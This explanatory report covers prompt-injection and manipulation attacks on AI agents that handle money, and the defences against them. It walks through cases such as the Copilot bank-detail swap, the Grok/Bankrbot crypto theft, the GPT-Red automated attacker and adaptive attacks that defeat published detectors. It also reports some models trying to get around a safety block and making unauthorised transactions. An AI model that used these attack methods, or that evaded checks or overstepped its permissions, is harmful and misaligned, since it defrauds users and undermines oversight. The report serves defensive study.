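
### False bank details in a trusted answer

In August 2024, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity demonstrated an attack in which Microsoft 365 Copilot gave an employee an attacker's bank details in place of a supplier's. According to TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections*, the attacker hid instructions in the code of a harmless-looking email. The employee didn't have to open it, because Copilot searches the mailbox itself. When the employee asked a question the attacker had anticipated, Copilot retrieved the email, followed the instructions and replaced the bank details in its answer. Copilot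 did not send any money, so the attack relied on the employee to make the transfer.

Copilot normally cites the files behind an answer so that users can check it. Schwartz reported in *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* (2024) that in the demonstration, Copilot still cited information the victim had created when it gave the wrong account number. An employee who opened the cited file would presumably have seen the correct number, but people use Copilot largely to avoid opening files.

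Lazzaro (2024), in *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’*, describes a simpler version. The attacker sends an email that presents the attacker's account as the supplier's, and Copilot finds that email when an employee asks for the supplier's bank details. This version may need no hidden instructions, so a filter that looks for them could miss it. Criminals have long sent false bank details by email, but an employee who reads such an email can see who sent it, while Copilot's answer may omit the sender.

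The attacker has to guess roughly what the victim will ask. Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024) argues that this is easy, because Microsoft suggests prompts to users, such as a request to summarise their email. A question about one supplier's bank details is harder to predict, and an attacker would probably need to know whom the company pays.

Zenity Labs identified ten security mechanisms in Copilot but said that, as of 11 August 2024, none of Microsoft's existing security controls blocked or detected the attack. Zenity's researchers expected Microsoft to block the wording they had used, and estimated that finding a replacement would take a few minutes on average and a few hours at most. Microsoft's head of AI incident detection and response said the company was working with Bargury to address the flaws. It is unclear which of Microsoft's later changes to Copilot, if any, stopped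 this attack.

Zenity Labs later reported that MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had added the payment demonstration as a case study. The listing makes the method easier for defenders to study, but it isn't evidence that criminals have used it. Zenity sells security for AI systems, so it benefits from the attention.

An intruder who already controls a mailbox can use Copilot to prepare a more conventional fraud. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a simulation in which attackers had taken over a chief executive's account. They asked Copilot about pending transfers, and it found one for $247,500 awaiting final approval. They had Copilot write to the finance team in the chief executive's style, naming the transaction and requesting an urgent change to the recipient's bank account.

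As with other intruders, there was no injection to detect. The finance team received the false information. Copilot sped up the fraud by finding a payment already under way and imitating the person with authority over it. Barracuda is a security vendor, and its simulation doesn't show how often a finance team would make the change.

### The choice of what to buy

An agent can pay the correct account the agreed amount and still make a bad purchase because a seller has influenced its choice. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which customers' agents ordered meals and home improvements from businesses' agents. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer. A dishonest seller could exploit this preference without hiding any instructions.

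The researchers also had some sellers use false credentials, claims of popularity and prompt injection. Prompt injection led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the dishonest seller. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every type of manipulation. These models are now old, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how current models would behave. A preference for the first offer is still worth testing for because it can look like ordinary shopping.

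Companies also try to influence assistants before a purchase begins. Microsoft describes companies that embed prompts meant to change which sources an assistant remembers and recommends. If an assistant stores a company's recommendation in memory, it may favour that company weeks later, when the user asks where to buy something. The effect varies between assistants and has changed as their makers added protections.

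In tests, current models differed widely in how well they handled dishonest sellers. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models small budgets to buy financial data. The agents paid in USDC, a digital currency that the researchers valued at one dollar per unit, through a payment system called x402. An agent asks a seller's website for data, and the site replies with machine-readable payment instructions. The agent has to judge these details, which the seller supplies, before it pays and repeats its request.

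Each model attempted 80 payment tasks, one of which was to calculate the combined market value of two companies from their share prices and share counts. For each task, the model had to choose among simulated sellers, stay within its budget and submit an expense report. Ordinary software compared its answer and report with the sellers' quotes, the deliveries and the recorded payments. In 26 of the tasks, dishonest sellers were the main difficulty.

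Three models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon) failed only one task each and made no payment or budget errors. But nine of the 12 models fell for a seller's trap at least once. Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.2 were among them, each accepting one wrong delivery, while GPT-6 Astra avoided all 127 traps it encountered. Results for six of the models show that those that handled ordinary purchases well did not always resist dishonest sellers.

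| Model | Calculation tasks passed | Budget tasks passed | Dishonest-seller tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 100% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.3% | 100% | 96.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 70.4% | 92.6% | 46.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.9% | 100% | 26.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 51.9% | 74.1% | 7.7% |

The most effective trap was a request to pay again for data the agent had already bought. Agents paid in 52 of 108 such encounters, or 48%. They also accepted a quote above the seller's listed price in 60 of 343 encounters, or 17%. These two traps accounted for 112 of the 141 successful scams. Both deceptions are simple, and ordinary software could catch them by searching past receipts for the same item and comparing each quote with the listed price. Chen and colleagues recommend making these checks before payment.

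Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay twice, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine. In one task, each had already spent $0.012 when a seller demanded another $0.001 for the same document. Sonnet paid, spending $0.013 in total, and failed the task. Opus refused, bought the document from another seller for $0.010 and passed, spending $0.022 in total. Refusing was probably the safer habit, since a seller who gets paid twice can ask again, but in this task buying from another seller cost the client $0.009 more than paying the first one again.

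That example matters for the benchmark's main result, an estimate of how much of every $100 each model wastes. The estimate includes the cost of running the model and the cost of the data. A failed payment task counts as entirely wasted, so a duplicate charge of $0.001 can make the whole cost of a run count as waste. Chen and colleagues also gave the models 76 research questions and counted the cost as wasted in proportion to the marks missed. If spending is split equally between payment tasks and research, the waste per $100 is 50 × r_P + 50 × r_F, where r_P and r_F are the shares wasted on each.

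For Claude Fable 5.2, the shares were 2.7% and 39.2%. The formula gives about $21, the lowest of the 12 models, but $19.60 of this comes from imperfect research answers and none from payment errors. GPT-6 Luna had the highest estimate, $70.8. These are estimates of poor value for money, not rates of theft. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each spent $0.030 on three web searches to answer a question about cryptocurrency investments, but Sol scored 100 out of 100 and Luna scored zero.

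Chen, Hsieh and Fu work for BlockRun, which runs the gateway they used to test the models and so has an interest in how businesses let agents spend money. They ran each task once per model, with tiny budgets. A model might be more careful with $10,000 than with a tenth of a cent, or an attacker might try harder to deceive it for the larger sum.

### Trading agents and false news

An agent that trades shares decides what to buy and sell based partly on news, which an attacker can fake. An attacker who has bet that a share price will fall makes money when enough agents sell, without any agent having to pay the attacker directly.

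Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, tested how three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) would manage a shareholding. All three sold everything after a single fake headline. They did the same in response to old hoaxes, including a false press release from 2000 that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. Investors fell for that release too, but many AI agents may share the same model and news feed, so they can make the same mistake at the same time.

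To study that effect, Wang and Saxena simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made the same decisions as the tested models. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run. Each agent sold its entire holding in one order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. US exchanges can pause trading when a share price moves too far, but this safeguard never triggered in the 300 headline runs.

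The agents could also make a crash worse without planted false news. In a simulation of a fall the size of the 2010 "Flash Crash", in which American share prices briefly plunged, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened the drop from 9.2% to 17.3%. Two controls outside the model removed both effects. One froze orders without waiting for the model to respond, and the other set a hard limit on losses.

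Wang and Saxena looked for such controls in 15 academic designs for trading agents. None of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model, and none combined a record of where information came from with a check against other sources. Seven designs had published code, but none of it enforced a loss limit or a maximum holding outside the model.

These omissions are less alarming in a research project than in a live product, because none of the seven code releases could itself carry out a trade, and a brokerage might add its own limits. In the simulation, hundreds of agents made the same decisions about one share at almost the same time, but real agents may use different models, receive news at different times or hold different shares. The ratings of the designs also depended on judgement, and an AI assessment differed from that of the human experts on 53% of individual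 ratings.

Other researchers have attacked trading agents more directly. Wang and Saxena cite experiments in which false headlines reduced a system's trading profit and in which poisoned social media posts spread through groups of agents. The number of possible targets is growing. Robinhood, an American brokerage, reported more than 150,000 agent-run trading accounts by September 2026.

### Changing the payee or the amount

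An agent may understand what the user wants but still fill in the payment request incorrectly because it followed an attacker's instructions. AgentDojo, the 2024 test environment described earlier, uses a simulated bank to measure how often this happens.

In the bill-paying task, the agent should find the account number and amount in a bill saved as a text file, then send the payment. The tester adds one of the attacker's goals to the bill as an instruction, so the agent reads it along with the genuine payment details before choosing which functions to call.

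Software examines what happened in the simulated bank and scores separately whether the agent paid the user's bill correctly and whether it sent the money to the attacker. An agent that tells the user it ignored the attack still fails if it sent the money. An agent can also pay the bill and then the attacker. That may be the attacker's best result, because the user sees a paid bill and has no immediate reason to check the account.

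Pairing each of the bank's user tasks with each attacker goal gives 144 combinations. AgentDojo also includes simulated office, messaging and travel systems, for a total of 629 combinations. In the original results, the models completed fewer than 66% of the user tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded less than 25% of the time against the best-performing agents, and adding a separate attack detector reduced this to 8%.

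Those 2024 figures are out of date, and they also understated how often determined attackers would succeed. In the AgentDojo tests by the US agency CAISI described earlier, newly written attacks succeeded far more often than existing ones. A low success rate for AgentDojo's original attacks would be weaker evidence of security today than in 2024, because the attacks have been public for two years and developers can train models to recognise them.

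Newer models are still vulnerable. Wang and Saxena cite studies in which indirect prompt injection succeeded against models in the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 3 families. A few of the models in Zscaler's test also paid the fake licence fee. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect record against dishonest sellers in *Agent Money Benchmark*, where the traps included payees that resembled the correct one. This is encouraging, but a model may be much better at handling sellers who ask for too much money than documents that contain hidden instructions.

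AgentDojo's bill-paying task also leaves out a simple fraud in which the bill contains no hidden instructions and the attacker has only replaced the supplier's account number with their own. An agent that pays this bill has followed the user's request exactly. A model could resist every injection in the test and still pay every forged bill, because the bill doesn't contain the information needed to spot the forgery. The agent would have to compare the account number with an independent record, such as the details the company used for earlier payments.

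### An order from someone without authority

On 4 May 2026, an attacker got Grok, the AI chatbot that answers users publicly on the social network X, to post a payment order that Bankrbot carried out. Bankrbot can send cryptocurrency in response to posts. Bankr, the service behind it, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and Grok's account had one.

CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack from public posts and the transaction record. Before the theft, Grok's wallet received a Bankr membership token that widened its permission to make transfers. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker sent the token as a gift. The attacker then posted a payment instruction in Morse code, and Grok reportedly translated it into plain English in a public reply that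 tagged Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order and sent 3 billion DRB tokens to the attacker's wallet. The attacker later deleted the original post, so CryptoSlate could not examine it directly.

The main design error was to treat a post from Grok's account as proof that the wallet's owner had authorised a payment. That assumption is risky but understandable for a person's account, since other people cannot normally post from it. But Grok's account replies to strangers, who can therefore influence what it posts. The attack did not require Grok to have a payment tool, because Bankrbot was monitoring Grok's public replies and had permission to spend from the wallet.

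CryptoSlate suggests that a check on Grok's replies could have removed text that resembled a command. This might have stopped the attack, but xAI, which makes Grok, cannot know how every other bot on X will interpret a reply, and translating Morse code is a normal request. Bankrbot was the better place for a check because that was where the text would trigger a payment.

Bankr once had such a check. Its developer said an earlier version ignored Grok's replies to prevent one AI system from passing an injection to another, but the developers did not carry that protection into a complete rewrite. Bankr has since added a stronger block on Grok's account, but the same problem could arise with any other AI account that has a wallet and replies to strangers.

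Owners can also restrict which network addresses may use their access keys, limit what those keys can do, and stop Bankrbot from acting on X replies. These controls help only if somebody turns them on, and Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet. The gifted token added to the risk by expanding the wallet's powers when apparently nobody was managing it.

Published accounts differ on the transfer's value. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* puts it at about $200,000, while the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, an AI-generated entry, gives two overlapping ranges.

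| Account | Value of the tokens |
|---|---|
| BeInCrypto | $150,000 in the headline, near $174,000 at the time of transfer |
| CryptoSlate | $155,000 to $200,000 |
| OECD | $150,000 to $200,000, and $155,000 to $180,000 |
| AI Incident Database | About $200,000 |

All four give the same number of tokens but value them at different prices. A total of $174,000 implies a price of about $0.000058 per token, $150,000 implies $0.000050, and about $200,000 implies $0.000067. The $174,000 figure is the most useful estimate because BeInCrypto ties it to the time of the transfer. The attacker may have received a different amount, since selling so many tokens at once can push the price down.

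Bankr's developer said that 80% of the funds had been returned. On the estimates above, that leaves $30,000 to $40,000 outstanding. CryptoSlate reported that the attacker might keep some of it as an informal reward for finding the flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group representing the token's community, rejected the idea that it was a reward and called the case theft. It said the attacker offered to return 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details. The remaining 20% was still under discussion when BeInCrypto published its report.

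### Why irreversible payments raise the stakes

According to CryptoSlate, once a wallet has signed and broadcast a cryptocurrency transfer, recovery depends on the other party, public pressure or law enforcement. In the Grok case, the attacker quickly moved the funds to a second wallet and sold the tokens. The attacker's X profile disappeared within minutes of the transaction. An alert an hour later would have been too late to stop the payment, though it could have helped investigators.

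Bank transfers and card payments give victims more ways to recover money, though these can fail. How much can be recovered affects how low the error rate has to be. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments of $50 and an attacker diverts one in every 1,000. The company loses $500 if it recovers nothing, or $100 if it recovers 80%. The loss can be much larger if the attacker also chooses the amount. At the same error rate, ten diverted payments of $10,000 would cost the company $100,000 before any recovery.

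A good test result may therefore be less reassuring than it seems. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, three models made no payment or budget errors in 80 tasks. If those tasks were a random sample of the purchases a company would make, the result would still be consistent with an error rate of up to about 3.7% at 95% confidence, or 37 errors in 1,000 purchases. A company that can cancel bad orders might accept that uncertainty, but one whose payments can't be reversed would need much more testing or some protection outside the model.

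Some payment systems hold money in escrow until the seller delivers. Mao and colleagues describe one in which a separate AI agent judges whether the seller has delivered what it promised. An attacker could target that agent. They also cite an unaudited figure of more than $3 million for payments between agents on one platform without escrow or any verification, which suggests that some businesses and users already accept final payments with little protection.

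### How much money attackers have taken

The Grok transfer caused a real loss, though most of the money came back. The other main cases are demonstrations, some of which moved no money.

| Case | Did money move? | Loss to a victim |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot's false bank details, 2024 | No | None |
| AgentDojo's simulated bank, 2024 | No | None |
| Barracuda's hijacked mailbox, 2026 | No | None |
| *Agent Money Benchmark*, 2026 | Yes, in very small test payments | None |
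| Fake headlines and trading agents, 2026 | No | None |
| Grok and Bankrbot, 2026 | Yes, tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000 | About 20% still outstanding after the return |

Payment instructions on public web pages show that some people are trying to steal from agents, but Forcepoint and Zscaler did not confirm that any agent outside a test had paid. In their survey, Mao and colleagues also describe some of their 12 routes to financial harm as more speculative because few studies support them directly. They count confirmed incidents, proofs of concept and experiments as direct support.

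The small confirmed total could mean that the attacks are difficult or that criminals have had few opportunities to attempt them. Large American banks do not yet let outside agents move customers' money, and many workplace assistants cannot make payments. Criminals also have simpler ways to steal that do not involve AI, such as sending a finance department a false invoice.

Some losses may also go unrecognised. If an employee copies a false account number from an assistant's answer, the company may record the theft as ordinary invoice fraud. Investigators would need the assistant's logs and the documents it retrieved to find the cause. A transfer on a public blockchain is much easier to notice, especially when both the instruction and the payment order appear on a social network. Cryptocurrency cases may therefore make up a larger share of known attacks than of all attacks.

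## Training models to resist and detecting attacks

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in text written by strangers, or add a separate detector that looks for signs of an attack. Both defences now stop nearly every attack in some tests, but they do much worse against an attacker who has studied them.

### How developers train a model to resist

Training for instruction priority teaches the model to follow the operator's instructions first, then the user's, and to treat retrieved content as material to work on. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise their unread email, and one message contains an instruction to forward bank statements to an outside address. The agent should summarise the messages and forward nothing. Developers create many tasks like this one and reward the model for responding correctly.

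People can't write enough good attacks to train models to resist them, so OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to write them (*GPT‑Red*, 2026). In each practice scenario, GPT-Red controls one piece of content, such as part of a file, a web page banner, the body of an email or a tool's output. It earns a reward when its text causes a specified failure. The models it attacks earn a reward for resisting and completing their original task, so they can't score well by refusing everything. As the defending models improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks to keep earning rewards.

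OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One type of direct injection that an early version of GPT-Red discovered worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the training did not make the model less capable or more likely to refuse honest requests.

Other researchers have tried to make the boundary between instructions and data clearer to the model. One method, StruQ, puts them in separate parts of the input and trains the model to ignore instructions in the data part. Another approach is to change the numbers that represent each token, so that a word in a retrieved document is represented differently from the same word in an instruction. An attacker can't fake that difference by typing, but the model still has to learn from examples how to treat the marked text, so the protection isn't guaranteed.

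### Where a detector looks, and how often it is wrong

A detector can screen the text going into the model, the answer coming out, or the tool calls the model requests. Input detectors are often small models that need little compute, but they don't check what the assistant later does with a document, as in the Bunq case. An output detector can catch a suspicious link or a false login request. A tool-call detector checks the proposed action, so it may catch a transfer to a stranger even if the text that prompted it looked harmless. It is less likely to catch an attack when the action also looks normal, such as paying a regular bill to a new account number.

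Auto-review, a tool-call detector in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, uses a second model to judge certain commands before they run. If it blocks a command, it tells the agent not to try anything similar. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of test runs, mostly by repeating similar commands, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's assistant reads 1,000,000 documents a day, of which 10 are malicious, and the detector catches 99% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It will catch about 10 attacks but also flag about 1,000 harmless documents, so only about 1% of its alerts will be real.

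If each alert takes two minutes to check, the company needs about 34 hours of staff time a day. If it blocks flagged documents automatically, it will block about 1,000 legitimate emails and invoices every day. It could make the detector less sensitive, but the detector would miss more attacks.

The company could also screen fewer things, such as only payments. If the same assistant makes 1,000 payments a day, a detector with the same 0.1% error rate raises about one false alarm a day, which somebody can investigate properly. This is a good reason to check consequential actions most carefully, though screening payments doesn't stop data from leaking before any payment is made.

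### How well current models resist

Developers publish their test results in system cards, reports on a new model's abilities and safety. Several cards include a test by Gray Swan, which runs public competitions ("arenas") where people try to hijack AI agents through content the agents read. For the version in OpenAI's card, Gray Swan selected 1,810 attacks from its arenas in early 2026. The attackers' goals included stealing data and making unauthorised payments.

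The Decoder reports the Gray Swan results for Anthropic's models, and Digital Applied (2026) reports the coding result for Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic's system card.

| Model | Setting | Tries allowed | Could the attacker adapt? | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test | 15 | No | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan's test | 15 | No | 2.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | Yes | 0.41% |
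| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's test | 15 | No | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's test | 15 | No | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker, indirect injection | Average per try | Yes | 0.21% |

The Gray Swan figures for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models may not be directly comparable, because the companies may have used different safeguards or versions of the test. Each company's improvement over its own earlier model is clearer. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, had a rate of 5.5%, and GPT-6 Astra's rate was less than a third of its predecessor's.

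GPT-6 Astra's two results also differ. If every try had a 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 tries would succeed about 3% of the time, but the attacks from the arenas succeeded 8.5% of the time. One likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against automated attackers similar to the one in its own test. People in a public competition may find methods that those attackers don't.

A company can lose some of this protection by choosing a cheaper model. In October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 Sol the standard model for paying ChatGPT users and gave free users GPT-6 Luna. 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on the models' system card, says Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injection attacks and Luna resisted 95.80%. If this was the same test used on Astra, attacks succeeded about 14 times as often against Sol as against Astra, and about 20 times as often against Luna.

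Newer versions of a model aren't always more resistant. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted how those models refuse high-risk requests after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks decline. Jailbreaks differ from hidden instructions in an invoice, but a company that upgrades its assistant's model still has reason to repeat its injection tests.

### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

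Developers can train a model on the attacks in a fixed test, such as *AgentDojo*'s original set, until it passes. But a real attacker can study the defence and then write new attacks.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that a fixed test can be misleading. OpenAI's older test used known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside apps. Sol had a perfect score on that test, as the security vendor NeuralTrust points out, but 27.0% of attacks in Gray Swan's newer test succeeded within 15 tries. OpenAI has since dropped the connector test because it is too easy for recent models.

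*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt. The researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The original papers on most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

The researchers' automated attacks repeated a cycle in which software proposed many attack texts, scored how well each worked, and used the best to write the next batch. In one version, the model writing the attacks also learned from the scores. Another made variations on the most successful texts, and a third used the target model's internal calculations to choose better wording. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

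| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special symbols | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt designed to prevent harmful answers | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Every case tested |
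| MetaSecAlign | Trains an agent's model to resist injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect suspicious text | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether a text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different task and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

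RPO and Circuit Breakers protect mainly against jailbreaks, while the other defenses address prompt injection. MetaSecAlign had reported that the fixed attacks in *AgentDojo* succeeded 2% of the time. The new attacks succeeded 96% of the time in the same simulated workplaces.

The successful attacks exploited how each defence worked. Prompt Sandwiching is meant to bring the model back to the user's task, so one attack presented the attacker's task as a step the model had to complete before the user's. Attacks on StruQ imitated the operator's instructions. Attacks on detectors often looked like routine office policy.

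MELON runs the agent a second time with only the instruction to summarise what its tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool calls as in the first run, MELON flags the tool results as containing an injection. An attacker who knew this added a condition to the injection that made the agent behave harmlessly whenever it was summarising.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions, including large amounts of computing power and, for automated attacks on detectors, the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A fraudster who hides text in an invoice would not normally see that score, but could practise on a copy if the bank used a publicly available detector. The results are therefore strong evidence that attackers can break these defences, but weaker evidence of how often criminals would do so.

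Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an Auto Mode in which a safety classifier replaces requests for the user's approval. Anthropic also trained the model to resist attacks and added checks on its input. An outside company then tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each on Claude Opus 5 in this mode, and none of the attempts succeeded.

In August 2026, a security researcher attacked the same combination with a method designed for it. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reports that the agent ran the attacker's code in 60% to 80% of attempts when asked to summarise a website. The sample was small, so the exact rate is uncertain, but it is very unlikely to be close to zero. The earlier test measured resistance to 72 scenarios, which did not include this attack.

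### Whether it helps to make attacks harder

Defenders can reply that a defence can be useful without stopping every attacker. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They consider detectors a useful but limited part of a wider defence, because detectors are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks.

How much the extra difficulty matters depends on what each try costs and what a success is worth. On OpenAI's own indirect injection test, the attack success rate per try fell from 3.77% to 0.21% with GPT-6 Astra. If tries were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 27 tries per success at the old rate and about 476 at the new one. If each try cost €0.02, as the bank transfer in the Bunq demonstration did, the average cost of a success would rise from about €0.53 to €9.52.

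That increase could make a scheme that earns €5 per victim unprofitable, but it would hardly matter to someone trying to divert a €10,000 payment. The bank would also have 449 more chances to notice the attacker, unless the attacker can practise on a private copy of the system and send only the version that works.

Automation may also make attacks cheaper. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the human competitors together broke every scenario in a selected group, while the automated search broke 69%. By July 2026, software had outperformed people in an OpenAI test that recreated an earlier public competition, with all attacks targeting GPT-5.1. The automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human attackers in 13%.

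OpenAI also used GPT-Red against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were still in testing in July 2026. OpenAI does not release GPT-Red, but criminals could eventually train or obtain something similar.

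Academic researchers have also continued to find stronger attacks. In *ECLIPSE*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) automated attacks on agents that make long series of tool calls. They tested 120 malicious tasks, such as collecting and sending out confidential data. The attacks' success rate reached 96.7% without a defence and 69.2% with a common safety filter.

The filter helped, but most attacks still succeeded in the worst case. The attacker in this test was a user of the agent who could also change its tool descriptions. An outsider who can only send an email has much less control, so these rates don't apply to the Copilot or Bunq attacks.

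### Google Workspace's layers

Google combines several of these defences in Workspace, its office suite, which includes Gmail and Docs. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on" from. OpenAI also said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

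Google's layers are:

- Fixed rules, which ask the user for confirmation, clean web addresses and restrict which tools the assistant may use one after another.
- Detectors, which Google retrains as it discovers new attacks.
- Defences that use a language model, whose instructions Google rewrites and tests against new attacks.
- Training that makes the Gemini model itself better at ignoring instructions in data.

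Google can change the fixed rules fastest, because that only requires a new setting. For example, it can block a particular pattern of text while it retrains a detector. A close variant may still get through, as with SearchLeak, but the block can limit the damage in the meantime.

Google learns about new attacks from its own testers, automated attack software, outside researchers it pays for reports, and public disclosures. Staff reproduce each attack and add it to a catalogue. Software then generates variants, some for training the defences and others for testing them. Google also attacks Workspace apps with and without a given defence to measure its effect.

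This process addresses one weakness of a fixed test, because the collection keeps growing. But a generated variant may closely resemble the attack it came from, so a detector could do well on the variants and still miss an unfamiliar method of attack. Gavish says attacks on Gemini now succeed less often but gives no success rates, so a customer can't use the post to estimate the remaining risk.

### What a company can rely on

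When layers fail independently, combining them can greatly reduce the risk. In the earlier example, 10 of a company's documents each day were malicious, and the detector missed 1% of them. If the model then followed the instructions in 0.21% of the malicious documents that got through, an attack would succeed about once in 13 years.

That estimate might be reasonable for crude attacks copied from the web. It is wrong for an attacker who writes text to get past both layers, because wording that looks like ordinary business can fool the detector and the model for the same reason. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined. If an attacker's text works 60% of the time, the lower figure in wunderwuzzi's test, about six of ten copies will succeed.

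Resistance to injection also doesn't make an agent reliable with money or secrets. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and told it when to ask the user for approval. The model still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the transaction tests and leaked data in 4.5% of the data-leak tests. OpenAI deliberately made these tasks difficult, so the rates in ordinary work should be lower.

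A company can reasonably rely on training and detectors when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as when an assistant sorts email or drafts replies that an employee will read. They are also worth having in a payment system, where they stop many careless attacks and may warn the bank about a careful one. But they shouldn't be the only protection against a stranger's text causing an irreversible payment or exposing a customer's confidential records. For those risks, the company should follow David C's advice to plan for the worst case and decide in advance how much a deceived model can pay or disclose.

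## Limiting what a deceived component can do

Giving a component only the access its current task needs, known as least privilege, can limit the damage if it is deceived. OpenAI similarly advises companies to use authorisation and policy controls that still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

### Matching access to the task

To answer "How much did I spend on food in May?", a bank's assistant needs one month of transactions. It doesn't need the functions that make payments or change the customer's address, so the software around the model can switch both off until the customer asks for something else.

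Deciding what each request needs is difficult. Developers can write fixed rules for common requests, but they can't foresee every request. Alternatively, the model can choose its tools based on the user's request before it reads any outside text, and the software then removes the others. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft tested this method, called Tool Filter, with GPT-4o in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. It reduced successful injections from 152 to 20. Ten of those 20 were in the simulated bank, probably because paying a bill and stealing money both require the payment tool.

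Developers can also restrict the model to picking from a short list of fixed actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer service chatbot that can show a link to the customer's last order or to the right settings page. The model never receives the result of an action, so hostile text in the result can't affect it. But without those results, the model also can't explain a bill or compare two orders.

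### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for a whole agent. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three abilities in a session: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by requiring a person's approval. The rule draws on Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" but adds changing state, which covers altering a record or making a payment.

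Meta applies the rule to a mail assistant. A bank could make similar choices.

| Property removed | Mail assistant | Bank assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reads only mail from trusted senders | Receives dates and amounts, but no payment references or uploaded bills |
| B | Runs in a test environment without private mail | Answers general questions without access to any account |
| C | Sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Explains spending and prepares payments for the customer to approve |

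A bank would probably remove C, because customers want help with their own transactions and most make few enough payments to approve each one. Removing C is less attractive for a mail assistant that answers dozens of messages a day. An agent's configuration can also change during a session. Meta suggests that an agent could do web research without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

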